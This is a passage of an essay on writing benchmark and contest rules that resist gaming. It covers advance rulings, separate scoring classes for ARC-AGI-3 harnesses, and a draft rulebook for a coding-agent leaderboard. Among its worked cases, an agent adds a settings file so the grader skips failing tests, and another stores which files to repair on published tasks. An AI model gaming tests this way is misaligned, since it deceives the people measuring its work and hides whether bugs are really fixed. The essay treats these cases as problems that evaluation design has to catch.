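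Worked examples are most useful for conduct that looks innocent. SPEC requires that anyone be able to compile all the programs in a suite in one go. In one of its examples, a tester's computer runs out of some resource and crashes, so the tester compiles the programs one at a time. SPEC does not allow this, though many people would consider it an ordinary workaround.

Advance rulings help with new techniques. AIcrowd invites entrants who are unsure about a method to email before they submit. It also asks them to report operations whose compute Flopscope measures incorrectly instead of exploiting them, and feedback can earn a prize, typically $500 to $5,000. Paying people to report loopholes is sensible because they would otherwise benefit from keeping quiet.

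But an advance ruling has to arrive in time. One entrant who wrote to the same address about prize payments was still waiting ten days later. In a two-month contest, the organizer should promise an answer within a few days. If it misses that deadline, the entrant should risk losing the score but should not face a penalty. Answering privately gives the entrant who asked an advantage, but publishing the answer may reveal that entrant's idea. The organizer can publish a general version without the code, such as "agents may rank files by how recently they changed".

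A ruling helps later entrants only if they can find it. SPEC may rule on a question and then amend its rules so that the question doesn't arise again. MLPerf refuses to treat decisions as precedents and relies on such amendments. When a change affects scores, the organizer can recalculate the old ones. AIcrowd promised in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* to re-evaluate earlier submissions if feedback led to major changes in how the contest counted computation. But amendments can make the rulebook grow every year until reviewers stop checking every rule, as the American nursing home inspectors did. An organizer can limit this growth by deleting a ban once the software makes the banned conduct impossible.

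### Separate classes instead of a ban

Some techniques are fair but make scores hard to compare. The organizer can allow them and publish the results separately. SPEC does this with its base and peak scores. MLPerf has a closed division, in which everyone runs equivalent versions of the same models, and an open division, in which entrants may change or retrain them. CASC has an unranked demonstration division for systems that can't run on its computers or that belong to an organizer. The panel may also move a prover to that division if the prover mostly runs other people's provers without adding anything.

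The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the official scores for the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, adopted this solution after an argument. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, the official leaderboard allowed no custom harnesses, and for good reason. The Decoder reported that, with a hand-built harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness builders knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

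In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness lowered its model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent with a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarized older parts of long conversations. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excluded such settings to keep the comparison fair.

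Both sides had a reasonable case. OpenAI had not designed these settings for the games, and its customers can use them for other work, so a generalization standard would probably allow them. But each company's settings differ, so using them would make it unclear how much of a score difference came from the models themselves.

In September, ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it would report both kinds of result. Its testing policy now describes a "Standard" harness, which is the same for every provider, and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses the provider's own features for managing long conversations. It promises to report the results separately and label each one. The November scores come from ARC Prize's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

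| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

With OpenAI's harness, the older model had already reached the top of the scale, so only the standard harness could show the newer model's 7.6-point improvement. But the standard score alone would understate the performance a customer using OpenAI's features would get.

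People can easily overlook the labels when they compare scores, though. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW, a technology site, had made the same mistake. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, with 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2, so readers can easily repeat it. An organizer should include the class in the score's name and never rank scores from different classes in one column.

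Separate classes also allow fewer comparisons between entrants. Thirty entrants in one class form 435 pairs, but three classes of ten form only 135 pairs within classes. Giving entrants that store answers their own class doesn't solve that problem either, because a ranking of lookup tables isn't useful.

ARC Prize therefore also investigates anyone it suspects of targeting its test sets, takes advice from an academic panel, and may remove their results or bar them. It also has precise rules meant to limit overfitting. For example, commercial models are eligible for the main leaderboard only if they come from services that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push developers towards general ability. This rule is easy to check, but it excludes honest small companies, which have to use a separate community leaderboard.

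ARC Prize selects a few exceptional open-source systems from that leaderboard to verify. It accepts a score only if the results on public and unpublished tasks are close enough. For ARC-AGI-3, they may differ by up to 15 points in either direction. But ARC Prize expects scores on the unpublished tasks to be higher, because the public ones are harder. A system that scores 60 percent on the public tasks and 50 percent on the unpublished ones would pass, even though the higher public score suggests it may have been tuned to those tasks. A range centred on the expected difference would work better.

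### A draft for a coding-agent benchmark

Suppose an organizer has 300 published tasks, each a bug in a public software project. An agent receives the project and a bug report, and hidden tests check its repair. The organizer also writes 100 fresh tasks for each round. A score of 50 percent on those has a standard error of 5 points, too large for a close ranking, so the organizer ranks agents on the published tasks and uses the fresh ones for review. The conditions might read:

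> 1. The score is meant to show how well an agent repairs bugs in public software projects it has not seen before.
>
> 2. People who privately share code, data or scores for this benchmark count as one entrant. No entrant may:
>
>    (a) make more than ten scored runs in a round, not counting runs that crash before the first task;
>
>    (b) put the official repair for a task into the agent's instructions, files or training data;
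>
>    (c) let the agent use the internet during a run, except to reach the language model named in the entry;
>
>    (d) let the agent open or change files outside the task's folder.
>
> 3. Every technique must be likely to help repair bugs in other projects. The panel will consider how many other projects could trigger the technique, how the entrant chose its settings, whether its gain on fresh tasks is at least half its gain on published ones, and whether a programmer would accept the repairs.
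>
> 4. Entrants may always use a public model they did not train, whatever its training data contain. They may choose general instructions and settings by trying them on the published tasks. Their agents may run a project's own tests and try again.
>
> 5. Clause 3 applies only where clauses 2 and 4 do not settle the question. An entrant who breaks only clause 3, and disclosed the technique, loses the points gained from it but receives no other penalty.
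>
> 6. The panel answers questions within five days and publishes the answers in general terms. Before announcing the ranking, it reviews the top ten entries and three others chosen at random, and tests them on the fresh tasks. Two members judge each entry separately. The entrant sees the evidence and has a week to reply. An outside researcher hears any appeal.

Clause 4 includes the words "that they did not train" to stop a developer from training a model on the official repairs, releasing it and then claiming the safe harbour. Other entrants can still use that model, which is a weakness, but few of them could find out what was in its training data.

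### Five entries

| What happened | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two groups in one company shared code and made eight runs each | Breaks 2(a); only the first ten runs count |
| An agent stored which file to repair in each published project | Fails clause 3; the panel scores it without the stored list |
| An agent ran each project's tests and tried up to eight times | Allowed by clause 4 |
| An agent added a settings file that made the test program skip failing tests | Fails clause 3; the panel cancels the points and the organizer repairs the grader |
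| An agent looked up programming manuals on the internet | Breaks 2(c); rejected, wrongly |

The stored list contains no repairs, so it doesn't break 2(b). The panel runs the agent with and without the list. The list adds 12 points on the published tasks but only 1 point on the fresh ones, far less than half as much. With only 100 fresh tasks, this could be bad luck, but it probably isn't. If the list helped the agent solve six more fresh tasks in a hundred, which is half the published gain, the panel would see a gain of one task or none less than 2 percent of the time.

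The skipped tests are a harder case. The settings file is inside the task's folder, so 2(d) does not apply, and the trick raises the score just as much on fresh tasks. A standard based only on whether the gain carries over would therefore allow it. Clause 3 prohibits it because the clause refers to repairing bugs, and no programmer would accept turning off the tests as a repair. The panel doesn't have to decide whether anybody told the agent to do this.

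The rulebook produces the wrong result for the last entry. The organizer banned internet access because agents can find the official repairs online, but this agent read only manuals, as programmers do every day, and reading them would help it in other projects too. Clause 5 prevents the panel from making an exception, which would also be unfair to entrants who had done without manuals because of the ban. The panel can publish the score in an unranked class, and the organizer can supply offline copies of the manuals in the next round.

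### Fifteen entries or three thousand

For an annual contest with 15 entries, the organizer can shorten the draft. It can run every agent itself on a computer without internet access and with the other files locked, which makes 2(c) and 2(d) unnecessary. It can leave most other questions to clause 3, since in the earlier break-even example, with fewer than about 33 entries, the standard took fewer hours than the rule. Reviewing all 15 entries for three hours each takes 45 hours, so the organizer doesn't need to select a sample.

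The organizer could also let the panel waive a ban, as CASC does, if an entrant asks early enough for the others to use the same exception. The agent that needed manuals could then have competed properly. In a field this small, the panel members probably know the entrants, so the outside researcher matters more than in a large field.

A leaderboard with 3,000 entries a year receives about 58 a week, which would take over 170 hours to review. A single contest can reach that scale. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions from the first phase of the ARC contest. For Phase 2, AIcrowd runs automated checks on every submission. It may invalidate flagged submissions directly or examine them further with help from AI agents, and people review any that remain unresolved.

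The organizer of the coding leaderboard could do much the same. Software would count runs, block the internet, lock files and search for copied repairs. People would apply clause 3 only to entries about to reach the top ten and to a few chosen at random. If two of each arrive in a typical week, that takes 12 hours. Clause 6 would need different wording:

> Scores outside the top ten are marked "unreviewed". A score that would enter the top ten is marked "provisional" until the panel reviews it, which it will do within 14 days. The panel also reviews two other randomly chosen entries each week.

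The large leaderboard also needs a longer list of safe harbours, because thousands of people will otherwise ask the same questions. It should change its rules only on fixed dates and print the edition of the rules beside each score, so that readers know which rules applied. Entrants shouldn't see their scores on the fresh tasks, since someone who could submit every week would start tuning to those tasks too.
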